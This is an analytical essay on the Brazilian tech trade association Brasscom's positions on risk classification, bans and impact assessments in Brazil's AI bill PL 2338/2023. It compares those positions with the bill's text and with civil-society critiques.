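# Brasscom on risk classification and the high-risk list in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

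## Brasscom, the bill and its risk tiers

Brasscom is the trade association of Brazil's information technology, communications and digital companies. PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) is the main artificial intelligence bill before Brazil's Congress. It regulates AI uses by risk. It bans a few, allows a longer list if companies take extra precautions, and places lighter duties on the rest. The rules for a given system therefore depend on how it is classified and who classifies it. Brasscom was arguing about both questions before the bill existed.

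### Whom Brasscom represents

Brasscom, whose full name translates as Association of Information and Communication Technology (ICT) and Digital Technology Companies, is a non-profit civil association under its statutes (Brasscom, 2025). In November 2025 it had 100 business groups and 43 institutional organisations as members, according to its sustainability report, *Compromisso ESG 2025* (2025). Member companies lead the working groups, including one on AI, that draft its public positions.

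The hundred groups are not equally represented on Brasscom's board, which has 11 to 15 seats. Under the rules in Brasscom's *Assembleia Geral Ordinária* (2026), the notice for its June 2026 board election, founding and full members, of which there were sixteen in the 2025 count, fill 9 to 13 seats. The 82 groups in the two largest categories share two seats. Laércio Cosentino, founder of the Brazilian software company TOTVS, stood for chair in 2026, and other candidates came from IBM, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Accenture and the telecoms operators Claro and Vivo.

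Gallindo (2021), then Brasscom's executive president, gave a more detailed breakdown of the membership in a May 2021 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Of the 90 member groups at that time, 47 had Latin American capital and 25 North American. Sixty-seven sold ICT services, 45 sold software and 11 ran social networks or platforms, with many groups in more than one line of business. Only 19 worked in AI, but more members than that have a stake in the bill, because it covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

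*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), the bill as Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed it, places duties on "suppliers", who develop a system for the market or for their own services, and on "operators", who use one professionally. Under article 27, both are liable for damage from a high-risk system whether or not they were at fault. For other systems, the bill presumes they were at fault unless they prove otherwise. That is still a heavy burden, so the tiers differ less here than one might expect. Fines under article 36 can reach R$50 million per infraction, and for private companies they are also capped at 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil.

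Cleber Morais, who heads AWS in Brazil, listed a predictable regulatory environment favourable to innovation, especially in AI, among the three priorities of his 2026 Brasscom candidacy. This was one candidate's programme, not the association's position. Benjamin Quadros of the IT services company BRQ, standing for vice-chair, put labour law first. Brasscom also presents itself as the representative of a sector much larger than its membership. Brasscom (2026) estimates that the sector was worth R$802.2 billion in 2024, or 6.8% of Brazil's GDP, and had 2.1 million jobs, including those in telecoms and the IT departments of companies in other industries.

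### The bill's path through Congress

In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists, the CJSUBIA, to draft a single text to replace three earlier AI bills. Its third meeting, on 29 April 2022, was a public hearing (Senado Federal, *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Pacheco filed the commission's draft as PL 2338 in 2023.

A temporary Senate committee, the CTIA, then took up the bill, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member in charge of the report. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists hearings in October and November 2023 and in July and September 2024. Gomes presented a substitute (a full replacement text) on 7 June 2024 and kept revising it until the committee approved it on 5 December. By then, senators had proposed 198 amendments. The full Senate approved the substitute on 10 December 2024, with four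 senators voting against, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

The Chamber formed a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as president and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the text was still being prepared and that further progress depended on talks with the Senate. Ribeiro's report was still missing, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). The Senate's agreement matters because any amendment by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate.

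In July, Congress further delayed its vote on the bill, until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October 2026, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

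### How the 2023 text sorts AI systems

The Senate changed several of the risk rules in 2024. In the bill as Pacheco filed it, the supplier is the first to classify a system's risk. A software company that built a tool to rank job applicants, for example, would make the first classification of that tool.

Before an AI system goes on the market, its supplier must make a preliminary assessment of the system's degree of risk (article 13). This applies to every AI system, with no threshold of size or sector. For a general-purpose system, which customers can put to many uses, the assessment must cover the system's indicated purposes or applications. A supplier that concludes its system is not high-risk must document its reasoning so that it can account for the conclusion later.

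The company's conclusion is provisional, though. The "competent authority", a federal body that the executive branch would designate, may reclassify the system after giving notice and may order a fuller impact assessment while it investigates. If the system turns out to be high-risk, all the duties of that tier apply. The supplier also risks a penalty if its preliminary assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

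The top tier, excessive risk, contains the prohibitions. Article 14 has three:

- systems that use subliminal techniques to lead people into behaviour harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the law's foundations;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end;
- scoring by public authorities of people's social behaviour or personality to decide their access to goods, services and public policies, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate.

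The ban on subliminal techniques covers systems with a harmful aim *or effect*, so a company could break it without intending to. The ban on social scoring binds only the state, and the words "illegitimate or disproportionate" leave room for argument about what it forbids.

Article 15 also prohibits police and other public security bodies from using continuous remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces unless a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it in connection with an individual criminal prosecution. Even then, the article allows it in only three situations: the prosecution of crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, the search for victims or missing persons, and crimes caught in the act.

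The applicant-ranking tool falls under none of this, but it does appear in article 17, which lists fourteen high-risk uses. The third covers recruitment, the screening and evaluation of candidates, and decisions on promotion and dismissal. Others cover the credit rating of individuals, student assessment, border control, and systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law.

This list classifies systems by their purpose, regardless of technique and mostly regardless of how likely they are to cause harm. Autonomous vehicles are an exception, since they count as high-risk only where their use could physically endanger people. The health entry has no such condition. It covers "applications in the area of health", including aids to diagnosis, and read literally it could include a program that books hospital appointments.

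Systems on neither list have no named tier but are still regulated. Article 19 requires every supplier and operator to have internal processes for transparency, data management to guard against discriminatory bias, and information security, among other things. People affected by any AI system also have rights, such as the right to an explanation of its decisions (articles 5 and 8).

For a high-risk system, article 20 adds more. The company selling the ranking tool would have to:

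- document its design and operation through every stage of its life;
- keep automatic logs, so that accuracy and discriminatory effects can come to light;
- test its reliability;
- check its data for bias, and put together an inclusive development team;
- make its results explainable, within the limits of trade secrecy.

The people overseeing the tool must be able to stop it and to disregard or reverse its output. Article 21 also requires public bodies to hold a public consultation before using a high-risk system, and to stop using it if they can neither eliminate nor substantially reduce the risks identified in its impact assessment.

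The algorithmic impact assessment is the most demanding of the high-risk duties (articles 22 to 26). It documents the system's risks, its effects on people's rights and what the company has done to reduce harm. The company must share both this and the preliminary assessment with the authority. The professionals who carry it out need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence". They may work for the company, but the authority can specify cases in which outsiders must conduct the assessment.

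The method has four stages, which are preparation, understanding the risk, mitigation and monitoring. The team records the known and foreseeable risks, the benefits, the probability of harm, including the number of people it might reach, and the severity of that harm. It must also state and justify the residual risk that remains after safeguards. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the team must consider even "incipient, incomplete or speculative" evidence. The assessment continues as long as the system is in use, with periodic updates and some form of public consultation. Its conclusions are public except for trade secrets.

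Congress would write the first version of both lists, but the authority could extend them. Article 18 allows it to identify new cases of high risk and of excessive risk, so it could in effect ban further uses without a new law. It must base each addition on at least one of nine criteria, which include large-scale use, a possible negative effect on rights or on access to a service, effects on a vulnerable group, past harm from a similar system, and low transparency. Several of the criteria are broad. Many ordinary programs, for example, operate at large scale. Before adding a case, the authority must consult the regulator of the sector concerned, if there is one, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. The article covers identifying new cases and does not mention taking any off the lists.

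Under the 2023 text, legislators draw up the lists, the supplier uses them to classify its own product, and the authority can overrule the supplier in a single case or add a whole category of use.

### Brasscom's statements on AI regulation

Brasscom put its views to Congress at four points between 2022 and 2025:

- **29 April 2022.** Gallindo spoke at the jurists' hearing, on a panel about the experience of different sectors. A separate panel that afternoon dealt with grades of risk, and Senado Federal lists no Brasscom speaker on it.
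- **10 June 2022.** Brasscom (2022) emailed the jurists a 21-page submission on AI regulation.
- **25 October 2023.** Affonso Nina, by then executive president, spoke at a CTIA hearing on the impacts of AI, including competitiveness and the labour market.
- **10 June 2025.** The association took part in a hearing of the Chamber's special committee, with slides entitled Brasscom's *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025).

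The CTIA held a hearing on risk categorisation on 1 July 2024. The speakers included representatives of the software association ABES and the industry confederation CNI, but the Federal Senate lists nobody from Brasscom.

The June 2022 submission is the fullest of these statements, but Brasscom sent it before the jurists had published a draft. It responds to the topics in the commission's work plan and refers to a "future" AI law, so it does not comment on the wording of PL 2338, even where the two cover the same ground. In the submission, Brasscom accepted regulation based on risk and proposed an impact assessment of its own design.

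The 2025 slides address the bill itself, but only briefly. Brasscom asked legislators to develop the concept of risk further before classifying hypothetical uses, and to consider how probable the risks are. It did not propose wording for any article. A charter of principles for AI regulation might have given more detail, but in November 2025 Brasscom still listed its content as in development.

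## Which systems Brasscom wants covered, and who should classify them

### The argument against regulating in advance

Brasscom began its June 2022 submission with the question of when to regulate. Ex ante rules set duties before any harm occurs, while ex post rules address harm once there is evidence of it. Brasscom aimed nearly all of its criticism at ex ante rules.

Brasscom's main objection was that legislators who regulate in advance have to weigh interests and risks without seeing the situations in which a rule will apply. It argued that such rules tend to be rigid, because nobody knows yet which points need regulating or how strictly, and that they rest on predictions that may prove wrong. Brasscom added that regulators bring their own biases and interests to these rules, and tend to think of one sector and overlook the others. It feared that such a law, applied to a technology still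 in development, would be useless or would stifle innovation.

Instead, it proposed basing the AI law on "responsive regulation", a theory that pictures regulation as a pyramid. Self-regulation forms the base and covers most situations, with companies writing their own policies in dialogue with the state. State intervention increases towards the top, where commands and penalties apply only in cases that strictly need them. According to Brasscom, the telecoms regulator Anatel and the electricity regulator ANEEL already worked this way.

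Brasscom also saw elements of responsive regulation in the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, because its duties increase with the risk. But the AI Act is an ex ante law, and so is any law that requires the kind of impact assessment Brasscom went on to propose. Brasscom wanted the law to fix less in advance and leave more to companies, but it was not really arguing that Brazil should wait until AI had hurt someone.

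Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of more than 50 digital rights organisations, wants the law to specify more. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argued that an AI system will perpetuate structural discrimination unless transparency and diversity are built in at the design stage. This kind of harm is difficult to address with ex post rules, which depend on somebody noticing it. A job applicant rejected by a ranking tool seldom learns why and cannot see how the tool treated other applicants.

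### Narrowing what the law covers

Brasscom then tried to reduce the number of systems an AI law would cover, starting with the definition of AI. It warned that too broad a definition could cover all modern software. It wanted to separate systems that learn from data and experience from those that follow coded rules, including ordinary automation. A system that learns is harder to predict than a rule-based program, which always does the same thing in the same circumstances, even where experience has shown this to be a poor choice.

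Demi Getschko of NIC.br, which manages Brazil's .br internet domain, made much the same distinction at the Senate hearing of 25 October 2023. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), he said he would not really call a fixed algorithm AI because, like a calculator, it always produces the same output for a given input. He added that Brazilian banks had been reading customers' fingerprints for thirty years with image processing that need not involve AI.

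However, the definition Brasscom recommended, which the OECD used at the time, does not draw this line. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, and that influences real or virtual environments. The system's autonomy can vary, and it does not have to learn. A program that refuses loans by applying fifty handwritten rules makes decisions towards a human objective, so it could well count as AI. Legislators would have to add to the definition to exclude such rule-based software. Brasscom's better reason for choosing the OECD's wording was that a common definition makes it easier to use the same system in several countries.

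Brasscom next asked for a law that covers only high-risk systems, leaving the rest to existing laws that apply to any technology. Article 1 of the bill that Pacheco filed a year later instead sets rules for AI systems in general.

It is unclear how much companies would gain if the bill left out lower-risk systems. In a 2026 technical note on the text the Senate had approved, CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, described the duties for these systems as few and fairly simple. Unless the system is generative or general-purpose, the company would have to tell people that they are interacting with it and respect rights to data protection and non-discrimination, which other laws already guarantee. If CGI.br is right, leaving these systems out would make little difference to companies. But *100 IA*, a study by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), mentions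 an earlier count of 29 duties for systems outside the top two tiers. The two organisations were looking at different versions of the bill, and a count does not measure how heavy the duties are.

Brasscom also asked for lighter treatment of systems that do not deal with people. It contrasted face recognition, recommendation and hiring systems with those that analyse weather data, factory defects, network bottlenecks or road conditions. The latter seldom contain personal data, and their output often goes to another machine. Brasscom concluded that these systems pose lower risks, and in many cases none. It argued that applying the same risk procedures to both groups would burden companies without helping anyone assess the risks.

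This argument is convincing for privacy, Brasscom's main example, because a weather sensor collects no data about people. It is less convincing for physical safety. If a factory system fails to spot a crack in a brake disc, the driver is in danger even though the system never handled personal data. A rule based on who could get hurt would cover this case, unlike one based on whether a system "faces" humans.

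Finally, Brasscom named uses that it considered to have little or no risk and wanted the law to exclude explicitly:

- industrial and technical uses, such as making a production process more efficient, "outside high-risk settings";
- network security and the prevention of cyberattacks;
- the prevention and detection of fraudulent financial or commercial transactions;
- the prevention and detection of money laundering;
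- predicting customers' complaints, so that a company can contact them first;
- measuring the audience of websites and devices, to check compliance with advertising standards.

The exclusion for industrial uses is partly circular, because its condition still requires somebody to decide which settings are high-risk. The entries on fraud and money laundering have a more serious problem, because by Brasscom's own distinction these systems often deal with people. They scan customers' transactions for suspicious behaviour, and a false alarm can block an innocent customer's payment or freeze their account. Brasscom gave no error rates for such systems and did not discuss how false alarms affect customers.

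Credit scoring offers an indirect comparison with fraud detection. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, which the network sent to the Chamber's committee in 2025, cited studies that found a high risk of unfair discrimination in credit scores. It argued that people may wrongly lose access to credit as a result. Fraud detection also protects customers from theft. That is a reason to allow it, as the bill does with high-risk uses, but it does not show that the risk is low.

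### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Brasscom's most important claim was that the law should not fix in advance which activities are high-risk. It wanted each organisation to classify its own systems that remain after these exclusions, case by case, according to how severe and probable the possible harm is and how many people it could reach. The law would set general criteria, and a company whose system might meet them would assess it through the AITDA, Brasscom's own form of impact assessment.

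Brasscom's two main reasons were that organisations that develop and use AI are best placed to know the risks of what they do, and that the method has to be simple enough for organisations of every size. It considered the model under discussion in the EU hard to apply and disproportionate for most organisations. It also asked that AI be compared with the process it would replace rather than with perfection, since people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

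Under the 2023 bill, the company also classifies its system first, but it must use a list in the law, and an authority can correct the result. Brasscom wanted no such list and opposed a central AI regulator. It wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors and a new council to carry out studies and make recommendations. Brasscom did not explain who would correct a wrong classification in a sector without a regulator. Recruitment is a difficult case because when ITS Rio matched the bill's high-risk categories with public bodies, the only one it found for recruitment was the CFA, the federal council for the profession of business administrator.

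Brasscom is right that risk depends on context. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, gave the example of face recognition, which may be low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when it is used for mass surveillance in public spaces. A list with a single entry for face recognition could not classify both uses sensibly.

But a list can name uses instead of technologies, and the bill's lists mostly do. The Senate-approved version, as quoted by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions. Its high-risk entry on biometric emotion recognition excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm a particular person's identity. A phone that checks its owner's face therefore falls under neither provision. The example shows that a list needs careful wording, which is a weaker conclusion than Brasscom's.

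Careful wording is hard, as Patricia Peck, a member of the national cybersecurity committee, showed at the CTIA's July 2024 hearing on risk categories (Senado Federal, *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). She pointed out that the exceptions to the biometric ban dealt mainly with public security, and that it was unclear what they meant for cameras in shopping centres, bank branches, schools and stadiums, or for drones patrolling farm boundaries. She said legislators could either keep adding exceptions or remove the examples and set only the parameters of risk. She also warned that a later reclassification could disrupt investments that companies had planned over many years.

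Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, shared Peck's concern about detail that quickly becomes obsolete. He said a use that is high-risk today may be low-risk tomorrow. According to Senado Federal, he proposed a council of regulators, businesses, researchers and civil society to keep the risk tables up to date. The council would address the complaint about rigid laws without letting the company that sells a system classify it.

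That company has an obvious interest in a low rating. The interest would be especially strong under Brasscom's proposal, because a system rated below high risk would fall outside the AI law altogether instead of facing lighter duties. Brasscom itself expected companies to respond to such incentives, arguing that they would invest more in safeguards if this reduced their regulatory burden. A lenient self-assessment could bring the same reduction for much less money, unless somebody checked it.

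Brasscom's submission partly addresses this. It argued that developers need their customers' trust, and suggested they could prove their good practice through independent certification. Both might help, but certification would be optional, and the customer is often not the person at risk. If an employer buys the ranking tool and it is unfair, the applicants suffer, and the employer may never find out.

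### The case for a list in the law

Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the law to list high-risk uses because the list determines which systems need stricter governance. It also wants regulators to be able to extend the list, under criteria set by the law, because technology changes quickly. Sector regulators would handle the technical details in their own markets. Each change to the list would follow public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, and the affected industries could comment.

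Coalizão Direitos na Rede also wants the preliminary assessment to be compulsory, whereas the Senate's final text made it voluntary. The network argues that this would not hold back innovation, because the law does not apply to research, testing and development before a system enters the market. Regulators could simplify the assessment for small companies and startups, or excuse them from it.

CGI.br reached a similar position for a different reason. It argued that risk-based regulation already transfers part of the state's work to companies by asking them to assess and manage their own risks, so making the assessment optional is contradictory. Without the assessment, a company may not know whether its system is lawful, let alone which duties apply. The assessment could be a short step in development where the company compares its system with the legal criteria, perhaps on a form the regulator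 supplies.

CGI.br would let regulators add new uses to the high-risk list only if they gave an express technical justification, considered both the probability and the severity of harm, and gave companies reasonable time to adapt. Brasscom had asked for probability to count too. The bill could accept that request and still keep a list.

Like Brasscom, both organisations rely on companies to assess themselves, but unlike Brasscom, they want a public standard for the assessment. This seems the stronger position. A company knows its own system best, which is a reason to let it make the first assessment, but its incentive to choose a low rating is a reason not to make that assessment final.

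Brasscom came closest to answering this at the October 2023 hearing, before either document. Affonso Nina told senators that Brazil should regulate the applications of AI and not the technology itself. If someone uses AI to develop a medicine, he said, the health regulator Anvisa already exists to regulate it. He objected to a regulator that would require every educational application, for example, to pass a check before it reached the market, according to Senado Federal.

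The point about medicines is good, but it does not help in sectors without a regulator like Anvisa. A list of uses is also a way to regulate applications. The 2023 bill did require a preliminary assessment of every system before sale, but a company would not have needed a regulator's approval to start selling.

Nina also suggested that fear of AI fades with time. He said in the same speech that face recognition was very new when he first saw it some thirty years earlier, and that people now use it on their phones and in airports. Coalizão Direitos na Rede cites press reports of failures, including a man detained in a stadium after a face recognition error and an elderly man in São Paulo whom a system mistook for a fugitive rapist. A familiar technology can still be dangerous in some settings, which is Brasscom's own point about context.

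Not all business groups went as far as Brasscom had in 2022. Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), a letter to the CTIA from 24 organisations, complained of an excessive governance burden, including the preliminary assessment. But it welcomed a more flexible approach to high-risk systems, with an active role for sector regulators. Brasscom did not sign the letter.

### How much the list catches

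To check whether the bill's high-risk list was too broad, ITS Rio compared 110 AI uses in Brazil with the 13 high-risk categories in Eduardo Gomes's substitute of 7 June 2024. Its researchers found the uses by sending enquiries to different sectors, with help from the Brazilian AI association ABRIA, and by searching national periodicals. They also searched specifically for uses in health, agribusiness, education and finance.

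ITS Rio classed 38 of the 110 uses, or 35%, as potentially high-risk. The other 72 fell outside the high-risk list, and ITS Rio gives no separate count of prohibited uses. Of the 38, 17 were in health, five in education, four in the justice system, three in recruitment and three in investigations by administrative authorities. Biometrics and two categories concerning essential services had two each. Five categories had no uses in the sample, including critical infrastructure, autonomous vehicles and border control.

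ITS Rio concluded that the bill would impose an exceptional regulatory burden. It compared its 35% with the 18% that a similar study found in Europe and the 10% in the EU's 2021 impact assessment. The comparison is weak because the samples were so different. The European study found AI mostly in marketing and sales, customer service and human resources, whereas health, agribusiness and education made up 83% of the Brazilian sample. ITS Rio warns that its sample does not reflect the Brazilian market, so the 35% is not an estimate of how many Brazilian AI systems would be high-risk. ABRIA, which helped compile the sample, had also signed the Fórum Empresarial letter against the governance burden.

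However, the large number of health systems does not fully explain the result. Health made up 42% of the sample, or about 46 uses. If the 21 matches in other categories all came from outside health, they amount to a third of the remaining 64 or so, which is close to the overall rate. The bill does not mention agribusiness, which made up a quarter of the whole sample, and ITS Rio treats it as generally outside the high-risk tier. More than half of the uses outside health and agribusiness would then be potentially high-risk. The list's coverage seems to vary widely by sector.

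The study is more useful on the wording. The June 2024 text counted health applications as high-risk if they assisted with diagnosis and medical procedures and there was a "relevant risk" to people's physical and mental integrity. ITS Rio gives two examples that could both count as assistance: a system that calculates the radiation dose for a cancer patient, and one that helps doctors keep up with the scientific literature. Their risks plainly differ, which ITS Rio takes as evidence that the category is unclear. The relevant-risk condition might well exclude the literature tool, but its developer would probably be the first to judge that, so some self-classification remains even with a list.

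In education, ITS Rio similarly found it hard to classify systems that personalise teaching or manage a school's administration, because the bill's category covered access to institutions and the assessment and monitoring of students. It recommended describing high-risk uses more clearly and giving sector regulators a larger role, while keeping the law based on risk.

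## When Brasscom would allow a ban, and the impact assessment it proposes

### Prohibitions

Brasscom's *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2022), its submission to the jurists, discusses prohibitions in a single paragraph. The paragraph starts from article 5, II of the Constitution, under which nobody has to do or refrain from doing anything unless a law requires it. Brasscom concluded that every use of AI should be allowed unless the AI law expressly forbids it. It added that even where a system poses an "unacceptable" risk, the state should prohibit it only if a concrete impact analysis finds that the expected benefits do not offset or mitigate the risks.

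Article 5, II of the Constitution supports the claim that a ban needs a law, but not the condition about benefits, because it leaves legislators free to decide what to ban. A law that prohibits social scoring outright satisfies the article even if nobody has weighed the benefits of social scoring.

It is also unclear who Brasscom thought should do the analysis. It may have meant that Congress should study a use before banning it. That would be a modest request, consistent with another passage that urged the jurists to assess the effects of AI regulation, including the economic ones. But the condition refers to "the AI system", which suggests an analysis of each product. In that case no ban in the law could be final, because any supplier could argue that its own system did more good than harm. Brasscom did not say who would judge that argument.

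Under the bill that Pacheco filed, legislators decide once whether to ban a whole category of use. A company that develops, supplies or uses an excessive-risk system faces at least a fine and the partial or total suspension of its activities (article 36), however useful the system is. Article 12 also bans AI systems in any risk tier that could lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination, although companies may still treat people differently for reasons they can show to be reasonable and legitimate.

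Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, want more bans than the bill contains. They argue that some AI uses violate fundamental rights directly and carry risks that are difficult to avoid, mitigate or compensate for. The uses they would ban include biometric identification for public security, predictive policing, emotion recognition and lethal autonomous weapons. The bill treats predictive policing as high-risk, and they object that regulating it this way amounts to approving it.

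Azevedo and colleagues base part of their case on the errors these systems make. They cite a police trial of face recognition in Wales in which more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts concerned innocent people. An impact assessment could take account of such figures, and better software could improve them. But their argument about surveillance does not depend on errors. If cameras can identify everyone at a demonstration, some people may stay at home, and a more accurate system would strengthen this effect. They also object to judging suspects by their personality, because they think the law should punish people only for what they do. Catching more criminals would not answer that objection, but under Brasscom's test it might, since a large enough benefit can offset a harm even when the benefit goes to other people.

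Legislators who write a ban into law still have to judge that the harm is disproportionate, but they do so in public and for everyone. However, a broad ban can also stop a useful application. The emotion recognition ban that Azevedo and colleagues propose has no exceptions, so it would cover an app that helps autistic people read faces. They would probably doubt that the app works, since they see no scientific basis for identifying emotions from facial expressions alone. Brasscom's concern about lost benefits is a better reason to word bans narrowly than to let suppliers reopen them case by case.

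### How the AITDA would work

Brasscom proposed an automated decision-making impact assessment (AITDA, by its Portuguese acronym) for systems that remain legal but may be high-risk. It compared the assessment to the impact reports that companies already prepare under Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD.

Brasscom said the AI law could require AITDAs. The law would describe their basic components in general terms, and organisations would fill in the details from industry standards and their own procedures. Brasscom opposed checking every system in advance for conformity with legal requirements, which it thought would be too expensive and would discourage innovation. It also opposed detailed requirements for the design, development and use of AI, which it expected would soon be out of date.

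The organisation would begin with a simple pre-assessment, comparing its system with the general criteria for high risk in the law. If there was obviously very little risk, it could stop there and save its resources for more dangerous systems. Otherwise it would carry out the full assessment, which considers:

- how severe and how probable the harm to individuals, groups or society is;
- how far humans are involved in the decision and its review, and whether this suits the context;
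- how large and how probable the benefits are;
- what people would lose if the organisation did not use AI;
- which safeguards could reduce the risks.

The fourth item includes the risk that an organisation might abandon a beneficial system merely because it could be high-risk, which Brasscom called the risk of reticence. The organisation would estimate this loss by comparing the results of using AI with those of leaving the process as it is.

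Brasscom's list limits harms to what the organisation can conclude "with reasonable certainty", but sets no such condition for benefits. Read literally, the list would let an organisation include benefits it only hopes for and leave out harms it suspects. This matters most for new systems, because nobody can yet be reasonably certain of their effects.

After applying its safeguards, the organisation would assess the residual risk. If that risk was low, the organisation could treat the system as not meeting the law's criteria for high risk, and therefore as entirely outside the AI law.

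This rewards companies for making their systems safer, which is an advantage over a classification that never changes. The bill rewards safeguards only when the authority sets a penalty, by counting a company's record of reducing risks in its favour (article 36). The weakness of Brasscom's version is that a system might be low-risk only because a recruiter checks every rejection, and once the system is outside the AI law, that law no longer obliges the company to keep those checks. Brasscom said organisations could use the assessment to monitor residual risks, but it proposed no timetable for this and no duty to report a change.

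The word "low" is also hard to define. In *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais*, a guide from the research centre LAPIN, Lemos, Buarque and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that there is no clear and objective definition of acceptable risk, so each assessor will decide for itself what is acceptable. Their example is face recognition, which IBM stopped developing because of the risks while other companies continued to sell it. They recommend that an organisation consult a supervisory authority before using a system whose residual risk is still high. Under Brasscom's proposal, whether the law applied would also depend on the organisation's own view of the residual risk.

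### Whether benefits change the classification

Brasscom also wrote that the benefits of an AI use should not directly affect its risk classification. This can be consistent with the rest of the AITDA if an organisation classifies the system by the harm that remains after safeguards and considers the benefits separately when it decides whether to go ahead. A very useful medical system could then be both high-risk and worth using.

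But Brasscom did not separate the two decisions. Its proposed assessment is meant to identify high-risk systems, yet it also considers benefits and the drawbacks of not using AI. Some benefits are also reductions in harm. For example, Brasscom listed the potential to reduce discrimination as a benefit, but a company could equally record it as a lower risk of discrimination. The benefit would then affect the classification, and the word "directly" would not prevent this.

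The risk management standard that Brasscom cited, IEC/ISO 31010, does not settle whether benefits should count in assessing residual risk. Brasscom used it to define risk by the severity and probability of adverse effects, which leaves benefits out, but also noted that some risks are positive under the standard. It would be clearer to measure residual risk by the harm people could still suffer, and to consider benefits only when deciding whether to use the system. Brasscom's position on prohibitions is less ambiguous, because it expressly wanted benefits to count there.

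### The comparison with humans

Brasscom wanted AI judged against the human process it would replace. It warned that regulators could block useful AI by holding it to a far stricter standard than they apply to people. They might occasionally do this out of protectionism, but more often because they failed to see the hidden flaws in human decisions.

The argument is strongest where delay would lead to deaths. If an imperfect system detects more tumours than doctors do without it, a rule that keeps it out of hospitals until it makes no mistakes will harm patients. Brasscom made the same point about life-saving tasks in general.

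An average improvement can still leave some people worse off. Suppose 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men apply for jobs. Recruiters wrongly reject 20 of the women and 20 of the men, while a screening tool wrongly rejects 25 women and 5 men. The tool makes 30 mistakes instead of 40, but it wrongly rejects more women. A careful AITDA would reveal this, since it covers harm to groups. Brasscom did not say whether the gain for men could make up for the loss to women.

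The scale of discrimination also matters. Lemos and colleagues mention recruitment tools that reproduced discrimination against women on a large scale, citing a press report about Amazon. An applicant who meets one prejudiced recruiter can try another employer, but this helps less if that employer uses the same software. Comparing the error rates of one tool and one recruiter would not show this difference.

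A tool can also be compared with alternatives other than the status quo. Lemos and colleagues propose testing proportionality by checking whether a reasonable and less intrusive method could achieve the same result. An employer, for example, might do better with structured interviews than with either its current recruiters or the tool. Some uses have no human equivalent for comparison. No police force could recognise every passer-by in a city without machines, so comparing cameras with officers does little to show whether cameras should do it.

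### A job-screening tool under both procedures

Suppose the company selling the applicant-ranking tool trained it on past hiring decisions. Brasscom counted hiring among the sensitive areas where AI had raised concerns about bias, so the tool would probably not pass the pre-assessment as an obvious low-risk case.

In the full AITDA, the company finds that the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. It retrains the tool on broader data, a safeguard Brasscom suggested, and the gap shrinks. It notes that a recruiter sees every ranking and that applicants get a faster reply. It then judges the residual risk to be low, keeps its documentation and sells the tool outside the AI law's scope. Applicants would still have rights under other laws, such as the LGPD, which lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions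 about their professional profile.

Under the 2023 bill, the retraining would be just as useful, but it would not change the tier, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. The two procedures differ as follows:

| | AITDA, as Brasscom proposed it | Algorithmic impact assessment in the bill Pacheco filed |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The organisation that develops or uses the tool | Professionals with functional independence, who may be employees unless the authority requires outsiders |
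| When | After a pre-assessment; no fixed timetable | Once the preliminary assessment, made before sale, finds high risk; then periodic updates throughout the tool's life |
| Which harms count | Those the organisation can establish with reasonable certainty | Known and foreseeable risks, plus speculative evidence where harm could be irreversible or hard to reverse |
| What the public sees | Nothing that the proposal requires | The conclusions, including safeguards and residual risk, in a public database |
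| Who reviews it | A certifier, if the company chooses; possibly a sector regulator | The authority, which receives both assessments |
| What follows | If residual risk is low, the tool can leave the high-risk class | The tool stays in the high-risk tier, with all its duties |

Neither Brasscom's procedure nor the bill's makes it quite clear whether the seller or the employer is responsible for the impact assessment. Brasscom referred to organisations that develop and use AI, and article 22 of the bill places the duty on both suppliers and operators. This is a practical problem for a ranking tool, because the seller knows how the tool works, but the employer knows which jobs it is filling and whether its recruiters ever depart from the ranking.

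Researchers or a trade union could compare the residual risk the company admits to with applicants' complaints. They might not see the tests behind the company's assessment, because only the conclusions would be published. If the company discovered an unexpected risk to people's rights after the sale, it would have to inform the authority and the people affected immediately (article 24). Brasscom proposed no such duty for the AITDA.

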